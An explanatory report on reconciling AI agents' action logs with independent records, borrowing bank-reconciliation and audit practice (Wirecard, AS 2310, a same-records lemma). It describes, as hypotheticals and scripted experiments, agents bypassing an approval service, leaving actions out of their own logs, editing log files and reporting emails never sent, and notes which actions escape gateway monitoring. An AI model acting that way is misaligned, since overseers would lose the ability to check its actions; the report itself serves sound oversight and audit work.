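# Applying payments and bank reconciliation to the action records of AI agents

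## What is payments reconciliation, and what would it mean to reconcile an AI agent's actions?

Payments reconciliation means comparing a firm's own record of its payments, called its ledger, with the records that outside companies keep of the same payments, and explaining every difference. The outside records come from banks, card networks such as Visa and Mastercard, and processors, which pass card and other payments between a merchant and the banks. A small firm may reconcile once a month with a bank statement and a spreadsheet, while a large online retailer runs software that does it every day.

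Firms reconcile payments because no single party sees a whole payment. Money leaves one institution and reaches another one or more days later, and each party records the part it handled. Most of the resulting differences are innocent. *Data Engineering Patterns for Cross-System Reconciliation in Regulated Enterprises* (2026), which covers matching records between company systems in general, attributes the typical failure to systems drifting out of step rather than to fraud. In one example, a broadband company activates a service on a Tuesday and its billing system picks up the change on Thursday. If that pick-up fails silently, the discrepancy can remain for months until an auditor finds it.

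An AI agent is a language model connected to other programs so that it can send emails, change database rows or issue refunds as well as write text. The software that connects them usually keeps a record of what the agent did, and the mail server, database and refund system often keep their own records. Reconciling an agent's actions means comparing these records, as a payments team would, and explaining any differences.

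### One card sale in four records

Take a constructed example. On a Monday a customer buys a lamp for 80.00 and pays by card.

The shop's till writes an entry in the ledger: order 1047, one lamp, 80.00, card. The shop needs this entry to know what it sold, what tax it owes and what money it should still receive. The shop has not been paid yet, but the customer's bank has approved the purchase, which amounts to a promise to pay.

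That evening the processor submits the day's card sales for payment and sends the shop a report. The report lists the lamp sale under the processor's own transaction number, as 80.00 less a fee of 2.00, leaving 78.00. The processor handles money that belongs to its merchants, so it has to account to each of them for what it collected, what it kept and what it will pay out.

The card network keeps a clearing record. The customer's bank and the bank that accepts card payments for the shop are usually different and don't deal with each other directly over the sale. The network passes the details of the sale between them and calculates what each owes the other after fees. Both banks rely on the network's figures when they settle. The shop rarely sees this record; its processor, or the bank behind the processor, does the comparison.

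On Wednesday the shop's bank statement shows a deposit of 1,462.00, which includes the lamp's 78.00 and the proceeds of other sales. A bank deposit is money the bank owes its customer, and the statement is the bank's record of that debt.

The same lamp sale appears as 80.00 on Monday in one record, 78.00 in another, and an obligation between two banks in a third. On Wednesday it is part of a larger sum and not listed separately. Nobody has made a mistake. The shop first reconciles its ledger against the processor's report, then the report against the bank statement. The two steps catch different failures. If the processor never submitted the lamp for payment, the sale is in the ledger but missing from the report. If the processor paid the money into the wrong account, the ledger and the report match, and the loss shows up only when the shop checks the bank statement.

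### A bank reconciliation, worked through

Comparing a ledger with a bank statement is the simplest case, since it involves only two records. In an invented example, a firm's ledger shows 12,400 in the bank at the end of May, but the bank statement shows 12,950. The bookkeeper ticks off every entry that appears in both, and four items remain.

| | Ledger | Bank statement |
|---|---|---|
| Balance at 31 May | 12,400 | 12,950 |
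| Outstanding cheque | | −900 |
| Deposit in transit | | +250 |
| Bank fee | −40 | |
| Returned customer payment | −60 | |
| Adjusted balance | 12,300 | 12,300 |

The firm sent a supplier a cheque for 900 and deducted it from its ledger at once, but the supplier has not yet cashed it. The firm also paid in 250 late on the last day of the month, which the bank will credit in June. The bank charged a fee of 40 that the firm learned of only from the statement. It also took back 60 when a customer's payment, which the firm had entered as received, bounced. These four items account exactly for the original gap of 550 (900 − 250 − 40 − 60).

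Neither starting figure was correct, and both are adjusted to 12,300. The bookkeeper notes the cheque and the deposit on the reconciliation, without changing the bank's record, and expects them to appear on June's statement. The bookkeeper must also make new entries in the firm's ledger for the fee and the returned payment, recording 40 as an expense and adding 60 back to what the customer owes.

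Bookkeepers sort such items by cause. The cheque and the deposit are timing differences, which disappear without any correction. The fee and the returned payment are events that only the bank recorded. The third class is errors, which the firm or the bank, whichever made them, has to correct. This example contains none, but if the bookkeeper had entered a receipt of 540 as 450, the ledger would be 90 short until the firm corrected the entry.

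Equal totals can also hide errors. If the ledger omits a receipt of 75 and a payment of 75, the omissions cancel out and the two balances still agree. A careful firm therefore matches individual entries as well as totals.

### What an AI agent leaves behind

A language model on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent when it is connected to a harness, which *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes as the code that calls tools on the model's behalf and records what happened during a run. A run typically starts when the harness sends the model a task and a list of available tools. The model replies with a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and supplies its arguments, such as the address and attachment for an email. The harness sends the email through the mail service and passes the service's response back to the model, which then requests another tool or declares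 the task finished.

The record of these steps is called the agent trace. *A²E* (2026), which presents an engine for auditing agents, uses a common trace format built from units called spans. Each span records one operation's start time, end time, status and some context. All the spans in a run share an identifier, and each points to the operation that caused it, so a reader can follow a model call to the tool call it triggered.

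How useful a trace is for matching depends on what the harness records in its spans. *Auditable Agents* (2026) lists the actions a record should include: tool invocations, external requests, file operations, database queries, approvals, and handoffs to other agents. It separately measures the share of these actions that appear in the record and whether each entry has enough fields to reconstruct the action. It gives the example of a log that notes a database call but omits the query and the data returned. In payments terms, this is a ledger line with a date but no amount, which gives the bookkeeper almost nothing to match.

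### Trace as ledger, gateway log as processor's report, counterparty log as bank statement

The correspondence that follows is an analogy, and in places a loose one.

The agent trace corresponds to the ledger, since the side that acts writes it at about the time it acts. A ledger entry for a cheque shows that the firm recorded one, but only the bank can show that the supplier cashed it. Similarly, a span for a tool call shows what the harness requested and what reply it received. *ExecWeave* (2026) points out that although spans can hold almost any fact, a span may contain the application's own declaration, which does not independently establish that the effect took place.

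The gateway log corresponds to the processor's report. A gateway is an intermediate program that an agent's outgoing tool calls pass through, and it keeps its own log of them. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) works through a constructed example in which a firm's agent emails documents to outside recipients. For one email, the agent's log gives a recipient and a hash of the attachment, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes. The mail gateway's log shows a delivery to the same recipient at almost the same moment, with a matching hash that the gateway computed itself, so the entry is reconciled. But a gateway can record only what passes through it, and its log may show that it forwarded a request without showing what the receiving service did next.

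The counterparty log, which is kept by the service on which the agent acted, corresponds to the bank statement. Examples are the delivery log of the recipient's mail server, the change history of a database, and the event list of a ticketing system. Like the bank's record, it is the closest record to the event, because the change happens inside the system that writes the log. The analogy is weaker in practice because banks routinely send statements to their customers, while a ticketing system may hold a history that nobody ever exports. *Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes to fill this gap by having services write receipts for agents' actions, which the agent's owner can later collect and verify. Its argument explicitly draws on accounting, where a record carries weight if its writer was present at the event and independent of the person whose conduct is in question.

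A small experiment in *Authority at Commit Time* (Salas, 2026) shows why the far-end record matters. Salas built a local system in which a central service had to admit every action before a relay passed it to a separate external service. When all traffic took that route, 18 commands produced 18 effects. Salas then let some actions go straight to the external service with their own credentials, which produced eight additional effects. A program that compared the external service's journal with the central service's records found all eight. The bypasses were scripted and ran on local machines, and Salas states that the method depends on the journal being complete. As with the shop's missing payout, the near-side records agreed with one another, and the discrepancy appeared only at the far end.

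The card network's clearing record has no obvious equivalent for AI agents. The closest would be a log shared by two organisations whose agents deal with each other, and few firms could count on having one.

The bookkeeper's classes of difference carry over fairly well. An email waiting in a queue is a timing difference. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (2026), a study that injects faults into agents' tool actions, describes a case similar to a bank fee, in which an agent updates a support ticket but never receives the response, so it doesn't know that the outside system has changed. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) describes an error in which the software approves an operation on one target but the operation affects another, much as a clerk might pay the right sum to the wrong supplier.

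Agents also often produce the reverse of the bank fee, an action that appears only in the agent's own record. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) lists this as a missing effect, in which a workflow finishes on the assumption that an outside action took place when it did not. At first, such an entry looks just like a deposit in transit, and the only way to tell them apart is to wait or ask the other side.

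Every line in a ledger is in money, so a bookkeeper can add up the lines and compare totals. An agent's actions have no common unit, so there is no way to add an email to a deleted database row. The records can at best be counted, and reconciliation has to rely almost entirely on matching individual entries. They also lack a running balance, which helps the reader of a bank statement notice a missing line.

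### Occurrence and completeness

Auditors test a set of records for occurrence (whether every recorded event happened) and completeness (whether every event that happened was recorded). Zhao and colleagues take these tests from ISA 315, an international auditing standard, and apply them to agents. A set of records can pass one test and fail the other, and comparing records with events in only one direction checks only one of the two.

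In the email example, the agent's log lists three external emails with attachments for the month, while the mail gateway lists four from the agent's account. An auditor who starts from the log finds all three emails at the gateway and can conclude that they were really sent, so the log passes the test for occurrence. This test cannot reveal the missing email, because the auditor looks up only entries that the log contains. If the auditor instead starts from the gateway and looks for its four emails in the log, only three are there, and the log fails the test for completeness.

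In a hypothetical variant with the numbers reversed, the agent's log lists four emails and the gateway's records list three, perhaps because the agent reported an email it never sent. Every email in the gateway's records has a match in the log, so the completeness check passes. Only checking each log entry against the gateway's records reveals the unmatched email.

The May reconciliation has the same structure. A bookkeeper who worked only from the ledger to the statement would find the cheque and the deposit but miss the fee and the returned payment. The bank's side would adjust to 12,300 and the ledger would stay at 12,400, leaving a difference of 100 that the bookkeeper could not explain from the ledger.

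The two-way test can be stated formally, with T as the entries in the agent trace and G as the entries in the outside record, both reduced to the fields that matter. Occurrence requires that every entry in T has its own counterpart in G, and completeness requires the reverse. Both hold exactly when T = G. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* uses a similar condition. It compares the observed changes to a set of files or other objects with the log's list of approved and executed actions, reduced to operation and target, and passes the run only if the two are equal as multisets, which are collections that count repeats. Ordinary sets collapse duplicates, so under a test that used them, an agent that sent the same message to the same person twice and logged it once would pass. In that paper, though, the same runtime supplies both sides of the comparison, so a fault in the runtime could corrupt both.

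G is itself only a record, so a perfect match shows only that the trace agrees with everything the gateway recorded. As Zhao and colleagues point out, matching cannot prove that no action bypassed every recorded path. A failed match also doesn't show what caused it. The fourth email in their case has three possible explanations: the agent sent it outside its logged route, the log dropped the entry, or a person used the same account. They leave the question open until some further record, such as the gateway's identifier for the sending program, shows who sent it. In payments, the fourth email would be called a break, an entry that still has no counterpart after matching, and a break starts an investigation.

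### Who has proposed it

There are few explicit proposals to reconcile agents' action records, and those found for this report all date from 2026. Zhao and colleagues propose that guidance name a second writer for every class of consequential action. The second writer is a party outside the agent's control that keeps its own record, and firms would routinely reconcile the two records. Dai and colleagues built a benchmark that compares the harness's record with a ledger kept outside the harness, checking in both directions to find actions that the harness's record omits and actions that it invents. Salas treats reconciliation as a backstop for cases where an agent bypasses the central approval service.

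*The Two-Ledger Model* (2026) borrows most literally from bookkeeping, but it reconciles the cost of using AI models rather than agents' actions. It uses debits and credits to match what a firm's own gateway metered against what AI providers bill. Each priced use of a model creates a debit to the project or team that incurred it and a matching credit for the sum owed to the provider. The provider's settlement records later clear that credit. This is close to ordinary payments reconciliation, since both sides are in money. It can reveal that an agent cost more than the firm's records imply, but it can't detect an email sent to the wrong recipient, because it compares only charges.

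The evidence behind the proposals is uneven. Zhao and colleagues constructed their records for teaching, ran no agent, and say they did not test the method. They also borrow only the structure of the audit questions, leaving out sampling and materiality (the auditor's rule for which differences are too small to matter). Payments teams have had to work out both in practice, as well as when to stop waiting for a matching entry and who follows up on entries that remain unmatched.

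## Who has to write the second record?

### Why a bank statement counts as evidence

A bank statement can settle a question about a firm's cash because the firm didn't write it and can't change it, though it can dispute individual lines. The bank keeps the account for its own purposes and would do so even if the firm never reconciled anything. It also has reasons to get the figure right. If the bank records too much, it owes money it never received, and if it records too little, the firm complains.

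Without those conditions the comparison is worthless. A bookkeeper who copied the ledger into a second spreadsheet and reconciled the two would find no differences, whatever had happened to the money. Likewise, if a harness writes a trace and then exports it to a dashboard, the two will agree because the dashboard's data comes from the trace.

All of this is true of the bank's internal record, but not necessarily of a sheet of paper with the bank's name on it, which is often what an auditor sees.

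### Wirecard: a match with a forged record

Wirecard was a German payments company whose books showed 1.9 billion euros in trust accounts at two banks in the Philippines. The money was supposed to cover risks from the merchants who used its payment services. On 18 June 2020 the company admitted the money was missing, and a week later it collapsed. Every financial document about the trust accounts turned out to be a forgery, according to Kurier's *Milliarden-Betrug bei Wirecard*.

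Wirecard's auditor, EY, had papers confirming the balances. The two banks, BDO and BPI, denied that Wirecard was a client. A BDO spokesperson, quoted in PYMNTS's *Philippines Central Bank Says Wirecard Deposits Never Made*, said that the document naming BDO carried forged signatures of bank officers. According to DW's *Wirecard's missing billions 'not' in the Philippines*, the head of the Philippine central bank said initial reports indicated that no money had entered the country, and Wirecard's management board then conceded that the balances probably did not exist.

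The ledger matched the outside confirmation, but the match proved nothing because the bank had not written the confirmation. According to a specialist quoted by Fortune (2020), fraudsters usually either forge the confirmation outright or bribe or coerce a bank insider to send a false one on genuine letterhead. Wirecard may have involved both methods, since Euromoney's *Wirecard* reports that both banks suspended junior staff who appear to have handled the forged documents.

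EY's defence was that "even the most robust audit procedures may not uncover this kind of fraud." This is partly right, because an insider can defeat a check that looks only at where a letter came from. But KPMG, a second accounting firm brought in for a special audit of Wirecard, had already failed to confirm that the money existed. And BPI's chief executive told Reuters that when EY asked in June 2020 whether the certificates were real, it was "very clear" that they were not (BusinessWorld, *Very clear Wirecard deposit certificate was 'spurious', BPI CEO says*). The banks' own records were correct throughout, so the failure was in how information from the banks reached the auditor.

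A court in Munich is still hearing the case about Wirecard's ledger. Prosecutors allege that the former chief executive, Markus Braun, and others booked invented revenue for years, mostly through three partner companies in Dubai, Singapore and the Philippines. In September 2026 the presiding judge said the court had found no sign that this business existed, according to finanzen.at's *Wirecard-Prozess* (2026). Braun denies the charges and says that the business was real and that others diverted the profits.

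### What auditors must now do with a confirmation

Auditors call a third party's written reply about a balance or transaction a confirmation. The current American standard for confirmations is *AS 2310* (2023), issued by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of listed companies. The standard applies to fiscal years ending on or after 15 June 2025, so it did not govern the Wirecard audits, but it deals with the same weakness.

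Most of its requirements concern how requests and replies travel between the auditor and the bank. The auditor, not the audited company, must choose which items to confirm, send each request directly to the bank and receive the reply directly from it. If the bank replies to the company instead, the auditor must ask the bank to resend the reply directly. If nothing arrives, the auditor must proceed as if the bank had not answered. A reply from an unexpected address, or one with no signature or no copy of the original request, suggests that someone may have intercepted it. For cash held by others, the auditor must either confirm the balance in this way or get reliable evidence by looking directly at the bank's information. In the Federal Register (2023), the PCAOB listed this requirement among the new provisions.

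A false reply from an insider would pass several of these tests, since it would come from the right building with a real signature. The standard does tell the auditor to consider what is known about the confirming party's motives and objectivity. Direct access probably gives better protection, because a dishonest clerk would have to alter the bank's own accounts, not just a letter.

These rules suggest some practices for agents' records, although the PCAOB did not write them with agents in mind. Suppose a firm hands its auditor three files: the agent trace, the mail gateway's log and a list of approvals. If the team that runs the agent collected and forwarded these files, it could have edited any of them, even if each came from a different system. The auditor would do better to read the mail log directly from the gateway.

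An auditor's confirmation request can state a balance and ask whether the bank agrees, or it can leave the amount blank for the bank to fill in. *AS 2310* says the blank form may give more reliable evidence. The equivalent for an agent is to ask a mail service for every message it handled from the agent's account in March, which tests completeness as well as occurrence.

An auditor can also ask the bank to reply only if it disagrees. The standard does not accept such a request as sufficient on its own, because silence could equally mean that nobody opened the letter. A firm relies on the same kind of silence if it treats the absence of error alerts from an outside service as proof that its agent's actions went through.

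### Four records, from least to most independent

The table ranks the records a firm might have of its agent's actions by how hard each record would be for the people responsible for the agent to change.

| Record | Who could omit or alter an entry | What never reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| Harness log | The harness, the team that runs it, and sometimes the agent | Steps the harness does not record; what a service did after its reply |
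| Gateway log, same team | The same team, through settings or stored files | Calls that go around the gateway; work on the agent's own machine |
| Gateway log, another team | The other team, and managers over both | The same calls and local work |
| Log of an outside service | The service and its staff | Actions on other services, and actions that use no service |

The harness log comes first because it is usually the only record. Dai and colleagues found nothing else writing one in any of the sixteen agent frameworks they audited. A bug in the harness can drop an entry, and the team can edit the file afterwards. An agent that can run commands on the same machine may also be able to edit it, unless someone has blocked its access to the file.

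That last risk is the easiest to remove. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026), a benchmark for agent systems, takes its evidence only from channels that the agents cannot manipulate. Its framework logs every tool call, resource access and message between components, and takes snapshots of the environment before and after each run. Snapshots would be useful to any firm, because a file that has changed between them shows that something acted on it, even if no log has an entry. This works for the benchmark because the researchers run both the framework and the mock services that the agents act on, but it also means that the evidence is not independent of the researchers. A similar arrangement would be of little use to an auditor who distrusted whoever runs the harness.

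A gateway is a separate program, so its log is unaffected if the harness crashes or drops an entry. A gateway is therefore useful against honest mistakes even when the same team runs it. *GatewayBench* (2026) compares seven gateways for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. According to the paper, a gateway also controls which tools the model sees, so somebody has to configure it. If the team connects the mail server but not the payment server, the payment calls don't appear in the log. The log also omits commands the agent runs on its own machine and web requests it makes with its own credentials, as with the eight extra effects in Salas's experiment.

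Whether a gateway run by another team in the same firm is independent depends on whom the check is meant to guard against. Zhao and colleagues accept such a gateway because they are guarding against the agent and the team that runs it, and that team does not control the gateway. *Notarized Agents* rejects it because the attacker it considers may control the operator's whole infrastructure, including proxies and audit systems. A firm checking one of its own departments can reasonably take the first view. A customer who has paid that firm to run an agent should take the second, just as an auditor cannot rely on a company's accounts department to vouch for the company's accounts.

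*AS 2310* has a test that could help in borderline cases. When an outside company carries confirmations between auditor and bank, the auditor must find out whether the audited company could override the carrier's controls, for instance through ownership or a contract, and must not use the carrier if so. The equivalent question for a gateway is whether anyone responsible for the agent's conduct can change the gateway's settings, delete its entries or issue credentials that bypass it. Two teams that report to the same manager might well fail this test.

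The outside service's log is the hardest for the firm to change, but it also covers the least. If an agent uses five services, each one records only its own part of the work. When the agent deletes files on its own machine, no service records it. *Notarized Agents* describes this as its most fundamental limitation, because an owner who finds no receipts cannot tell whether the agent was idle or acted without calling a service.

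Few services offer a record made for this purpose. *Notarized Agents* compares seven other projects that issue signed receipts for agents' actions and finds that none meets its requirement that the receiving service hold the signing key. In most of them, the key belongs to the agent's platform or to a proxy that the operator runs. The finding is debatable for one project, Signet, because the paper describes the tool server as signing its responses with its own key. The paper also reports that no services had adopted its own protocol in 2026. For now, a firm has to use whatever history each service lets its customers export.

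The company that provides the language model may also keep a record that the operator cannot edit, made up of each request the harness sends and each reply the model gives. Dai and colleagues used such copies to check their own. The provider's copy can show that the model asked to send an email, but not that the email was sent. If the harness gives the model a false result, the provider stores that false result too.

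A firm therefore needs to keep its other records alongside the most independent one. The harness log contains the task and the sequence of steps, which no outside service has, and each outside record can confirm only part of that log.

### Why the agent's own log can never be enough

Zhao and colleagues prove this intuition for claims of the form "every action of this kind met this policy", such as "a person approved every email with an attachment before the agent sent it".

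The proof uses a simplified model. The audited party is the agent plus the team that runs it. This party writes its own log and may sign it. It may leave actions out of the log, but it never records an action it did not take. An independent writer, such as a mail gateway run by another team, accurately records whatever passes through it. The audited party cannot control the independent writer or forge or alter its records. A "world" is one possible history of the period, including the records it left.

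An auditor applies a rule that takes the available records and returns one of three verdicts on a claim: supported, contradicted or undecidable. The rule is sound if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when it is false.

The central result is the same-records lemma. Suppose two worlds leave identical records for the rule to read, but the claim is true in the first world and false in the second. A sound rule must then return "undecidable" in both. The proof takes a few lines:

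1. The rule reads the same records in both worlds, so it returns the same verdict in both.
2. "Supported" would be wrong in the second world, where the claim is false.
3. "Contradicted" would be wrong in the first world, where the claim is true.
4. Only "undecidable" remains.

The lemma would apply equally to a cashier's notebook, since nothing here is specific to AI. The important question is how often such pairs of worlds arise, which the corollaries address.

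The first corollary, on coverage, is that a sound rule can never return "supported" if, in every world, the agent could have taken one more action that breached the policy without changing any independent record. If the claim is false in a given world, "supported" is wrong there. If the claim is true, consider a second world in which the agent also takes an action that breaches the policy, and the audited party leaves it out of its log. The log is the same in both worlds, and by assumption so are the independent records. Since the claim is false in the second world, the lemma rules out "supported" in both. This result always applies to an auditor who has only the agent's own log.

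A second corollary applies the same reasoning to approvals. If the only evidence that a person approved an action comes from the agent's own interface, the same records could exist even if nobody had approved it.

The third corollary separates integrity from completeness. Signatures and similar devices protect integrity, which means that nobody has altered the entries since the audited party wrote them. Under the same condition as the coverage corollary, no signature, hash chain or outside checkpoint on the entries the audited party submits can justify "supported".

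An auditor can contradict a claim that every action was approved by finding one action that certainly happened and is missing from a complete list of approvals. Supporting the claim takes more evidence, because it requires independent records that would have revealed any violation. A gateway's records are not enough if some actions can bypass it.

### Three emails, one of them missing

In this example, which adds signatures to an illustration by Zhao and colleagues, an agent sends three emails, a, b and c. A person approved a and b, but nobody approved c. The agent's log is hash-chained, so each entry carries a fingerprint computed from its own content and the previous fingerprint. The first fingerprint is h₁ = H(a) and the second is h₂ = H(b, h₁), where H computes the fingerprint. The team signs the last fingerprint.

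| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Emails sent | a, b | a, b, c |
| Agent's log | a, b | a, b |
| Last fingerprint | h₂ | h₂ |
| Signature on it | valid | valid |
| Gateway log | a, b | a, b, c |
| Claim that a person approved every email | true | false |

An auditor with the signed log sees the same thing in both worlds. If someone changed b afterwards, the second fingerprint would no longer match and the auditor would notice. But leaving out c doesn't affect any fingerprint, because c was never an input to one. The signature is valid in World 2 because the team did sign those two entries.

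Suppose instead that the agent had logged c as a third entry and someone deleted it later. The third fingerprint would have been h₃ = H(c, h₂). An outsider who had received h₃ before the deletion would see that the log now stops at h₂. Publishing fingerprints promptly therefore helps reveal later tampering. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, built a log of this kind for agents and posted its fingerprints to a public blockchain. Their full system caught every edit, deletion, reordering and split history that they introduced in tests, with no false alarms. But they list completeness as "an explicit non-goal", since the recorder protects only the events that reach it and may not receive all of them. They also say the system can't guarantee that entries written after an attacker takes over the machine are true.

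*Auditable Agents* grades log protection on a four-level scale. At the lowest level, anyone can change entries undetected. The second level prevents deletion and reordering, the third chains the entries by hash, and the fourth adds signatures that an outsider can verify. Moving up the scale makes a log better evidence about a and b, but not about c. A buyer who asks a vendor for "tamper-proof logs" may get the highest level of protection and still learn nothing about omissions.

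The gateway log distinguishes the two worlds because it contains c in only one of them. If c is in the log and nobody else used the account, the agent sent c. To settle the claim, the auditor also needs the approval list, because the gateway records deliveries but not approvals. If the list is complete and c is not on it, the claim is false. If the system that held the list lost part of it, the auditor still cannot reach a verdict on c.

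### Do the assumptions hold?

The least realistic assumption is that the audited party never invents an action. Agents and harnesses do record things that never happened, as with the missing effects described earlier. The lemma and the coverage corollary still hold without this assumption, because allowing invented entries only adds possible worlds, and the pairs that block a "supported" verdict remain among them.

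The result about contradiction is unreliable when the agent's log can list actions that did not happen. Suppose the log lists an unapproved email to a journalist, and the gateway has no record of it. Under the model, the email must have been sent, so the claim that a person approved every email is false. But the agent may have logged a failed attempt, in which case an auditor who relied on the log alone would report a violation that never occurred. Before treating an entry in the agent's log as proof of an action, the auditor should find the action in a record that the agent does not write.

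Invented entries matter more when the claim is that the agent did something it was supposed to do, such as notifying every customer affected by a fault. A dishonest operator then has a strong reason to add false entries but none to leave real ones out. Zhao and colleagues do not treat this case, but their lemma extends to it easily. If the agent's log lists fifty notices, all fifty may be real, or forty-nine may be real and one invented. The log is identical in both cases, so the auditor cannot tell them apart from the log alone. Wirecard's claim to hold the missing cash was of this type, because the question was whether cash recorded in its books existed.

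Wirecard also broke the assumption that the audited party cannot forge an independent record. Signed receipts would make a crude forgery much harder, since a forger would need the service's secret key and not just its letterhead, but they wouldn't stop an insider who has the key. *Notarized Agents* acknowledges that a service could collude with the operator and sign a false receipt, or sign an old event a second time. To handle repeats, it counts receipts as one event if they have the same signing key, agent authorisation, time (to the second) and content. To make collusion harder, it relies on the fact that a real action involving several services should have left a receipt from each of them. The paper presents this as an extra layer of defence and not a guarantee. Wirecard's forged papers bore the names of two banks, so receipts from several services help only if they really come from separate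 witnesses.

Even an honest writer makes mistakes, which the model does not allow for. If the gateway could miss an email, then for every world in which the claim is true there is another in which the agent sent an unapproved email and the gateway missed it. Read strictly, the lemma would never allow a verdict of "supported". Practitioners accept a small chance of error, which a second outside record can reduce. Suppose, for illustration, that the gateway and the receiving service's log each miss one email in 1,000. If they fail for unrelated reasons, both miss the same email about once in a million. If every miss comes from outages at a data centre that hosts both, the second log adds no protection. Separate ownership is only part of independence, so a firm should also ask what could make both records fail at once.

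### Who is legally required to compare?

Some payment firms must reconcile their records with an outside party's. In the United Kingdom, firms that issue electronic money or provide payment services must safeguard their customers' money, usually by keeping it apart from their own in a bank account. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the regulator, tightened the rules in its policy statement PS25/12 of August 2025, and the new rules have applied since 7 May 2026. Firms must now reconcile at least once every business day, with an allowance for days when relevant foreign markets are closed. They must check their records of what they owe customers against the money they have set aside, and also against the records of the banks that hold it. Because the second check requires the banks' records, a firm cannot comply by comparing only its own.

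The closest duty for AI agents is Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires that high-risk AI systems "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over their lifetime. Zhao and colleagues note that it does not specify which records would settle a given claim about the system, or who should write them. On its face, a log that the harness writes about itself could meet the requirement, and the article does not require anyone to compare that log with another. Technical standards may add detail. Two on logging, ISO/IEC 24970 and the European draft prEN 18229-1, were close to completion in September 2026.

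Circumstances partly explain the contrast. Customers' money is already in a bank, which keeps accounts for its own reasons, so the FCA could require a comparison without having to create the second record. Anyone imposing a general duty to reconcile agents' actions would first have to decide who writes the second record for each kind of action, and for work on the agent's own machine there may be no natural candidate.

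Article 12 has not started to apply to high-risk systems either. An amending regulation of July 2026 set the start date at 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment and credit scoring. For AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. An agent that only emails documents for an office would probably fall under neither annex, so there would be a second record only if the firm chose to have one or its customers' contracts required one.

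## How do you tell that two records describe the same event?

A firm that has a second record still has to match that record's entries with those in its own. The surest way is to find a number that appears in both. Reconciliation teams call the field, or set of fields, they use for this a matching key. Payments carry several numbers that can serve as keys, but none reliably appears in every record of a payment.

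### Where payment identifiers start and stop

In the earlier example, the shop's till gave the lamp order the reference 1047. When the shop charges the card, it can send this reference to its processor, which stores it and creates its own transaction ID. The processor's report usually lists both numbers, so a clerk can use one to find the other. The processor seldom passes the order reference on, because the banks and the card network have no use for it.

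At clearing, the bank that accepts card payments for the shop (the acquirer), or the processor on its behalf, gives the sale another number. This 23-digit acquirer reference number encodes the acquirer, the date and a sequence number, and it reaches the customer's bank through the card network. Refunds get one too, so a customer whose refund hasn't arrived can give the number to their bank, which can use it to search for the refund. The shop sees the number only if its processor reports it.

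In the United States, many bank transfers, including most payroll, go through the Automated Clearing House (ACH). The bank that submits a transfer gives it a 15-digit trace number, in which eight digits identify that bank and seven form a sequence number. The sequence number can repeat in other files, so the trace number reliably identifies a transfer only when combined with details such as the file's date and the batch number. If the receiving bank sends a payment back, the return carries the original trace number, so the sender can match the return to the payment. The recipient's statement may not show the trace number.

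ISO 20022, an international standard for payment messages, has a field for reconciliation called the end-to-end ID. The payer chooses an ID of up to 35 characters, every bank in the chain should pass it on unchanged, and the standard's bank statement has a place for it. The ID can be missing from the statement if the payer leaves the field empty, an older system in the chain has no room for it, or a bank combines many payments into one statement line. The recipient may also not recognize the ID, because the payer might use its own payment number and put the recipient's invoice number in a separate text field or leave it out.

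Even when two records share an identifier, they may label it differently. *Why Enterprise Payment Reconciliation Breaks at Scale* (2026), a post by the payments software vendor Hyperswitch, describes one event that appears as an order ID in one file, a merchant reference in another and an original reference in a third. Amounts may be in euros or cents, and a date may be that of the sale, the report or the settlement. Reconciliation software therefore has to convert the files into a common form before comparing them.

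People also leave identifiers out. Czekaj, Biegus and colleagues (2022), in *On the Problem of Entity Matching*, studied bank transfers to seven sports clubs in Poland. The clubs asked payers to put the member's ID in the transfer's title. About 65% of the transfers contained an ID, and 4% of those IDs had a formatting error.

### The matching cascade

Payments teams deal with missing identifiers by applying matching rules, starting with the most reliable. Software first pairs entries that share an exact identifier and removes them from the pool. It then pairs entries that agree on a composite key, such as amount, date and part of a reference. It scores the remaining candidates by similarity, and a person decides the cases where the score is inconclusive.

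The order of the rules matters because a loose rule can mismatch an entry that a stricter rule would have matched correctly. Workday's *Setup Considerations*, the guide to a widely used finance system, tells administrators to put specific rules before general ones. In its example, the system first reconciles a bank line for 500.00 that has a particular type code and the words "supplier payment", then reconciles another line on amount alone. If the general rule ran first, it could match the supplier's payment to another transaction for 500.00.

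Workday's basic mode matches records by amount and date alone, which is enough for a firm that makes few payments but fails when two payments of the same size fall on the same day. In the advanced mode, administrators can also write rules that suggest a match when, for example, the reference and date agree but the amounts differ. Lin's *Expanding Support for Complex, High-Volume Reconciliation* describes a similar approach at Modern Treasury, another vendor, where rules search bank data for reference numbers, email addresses or merchant names. Staff then review the unmatched bank transactions and expected payments side by side.

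How strict the rules should be depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Czekaj and colleagues observe that finding and fixing a wrong match takes much more work than supplying a missing one by hand. They therefore set their software so that 99% of the matches it accepted were correct, and measured what share of the true matches it found. Their basic model found 99.7% when the title contained an ID and 49% when it didn't.

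Comparing candidates with one another improved the second figure. A transfer without an ID tends to score poorly against every member, but the right member usually scores noticeably higher than the rest. Rescaling each transfer's scores to sum to one raised the share from 49% to 69.5%. Adding a second model that compared each candidate with the best one raised it to 83.4%, which still left about one in six of the true matches for a person to find.

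A wrong match probably does more harm in an agent's records than in a club's accounts. Suppose an agent's trace lists an email that was never sent, and the gateway lists a similar email that the trace omits. A loose matching rule would pair the two and hide both problems, much as two omissions of 75 can cancel out in a ledger. A club member whose fee goes to the wrong account will probably complain, but there may be nobody who would notice the omitted email.

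### How much is a partial match worth?

Software that scores similarity has to decide how much each agreeing field should count. Statisticians have a standard answer, which Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter formalised in 1969 for linking records about people. It uses two probabilities for each field:

- m is the probability that the field agrees when the two entries describe the same event.
- u is the probability that the field agrees when they describe different events.

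A field that agrees adds log₂(m/u) to the score. A field that differs adds log₂((1 − m)/(1 − u)), which is normally negative. Each point doubles the odds that the entries belong together. The table gives made-up values for matching a bank transfer to an unpaid invoice.

| Field | m | u | Weight if it agrees | Weight if it differs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | 0.95 | 0.01 | +6.6 | −4.3 |
| Surname | 0.90 | 0.005 | +7.5 | −3.3 |
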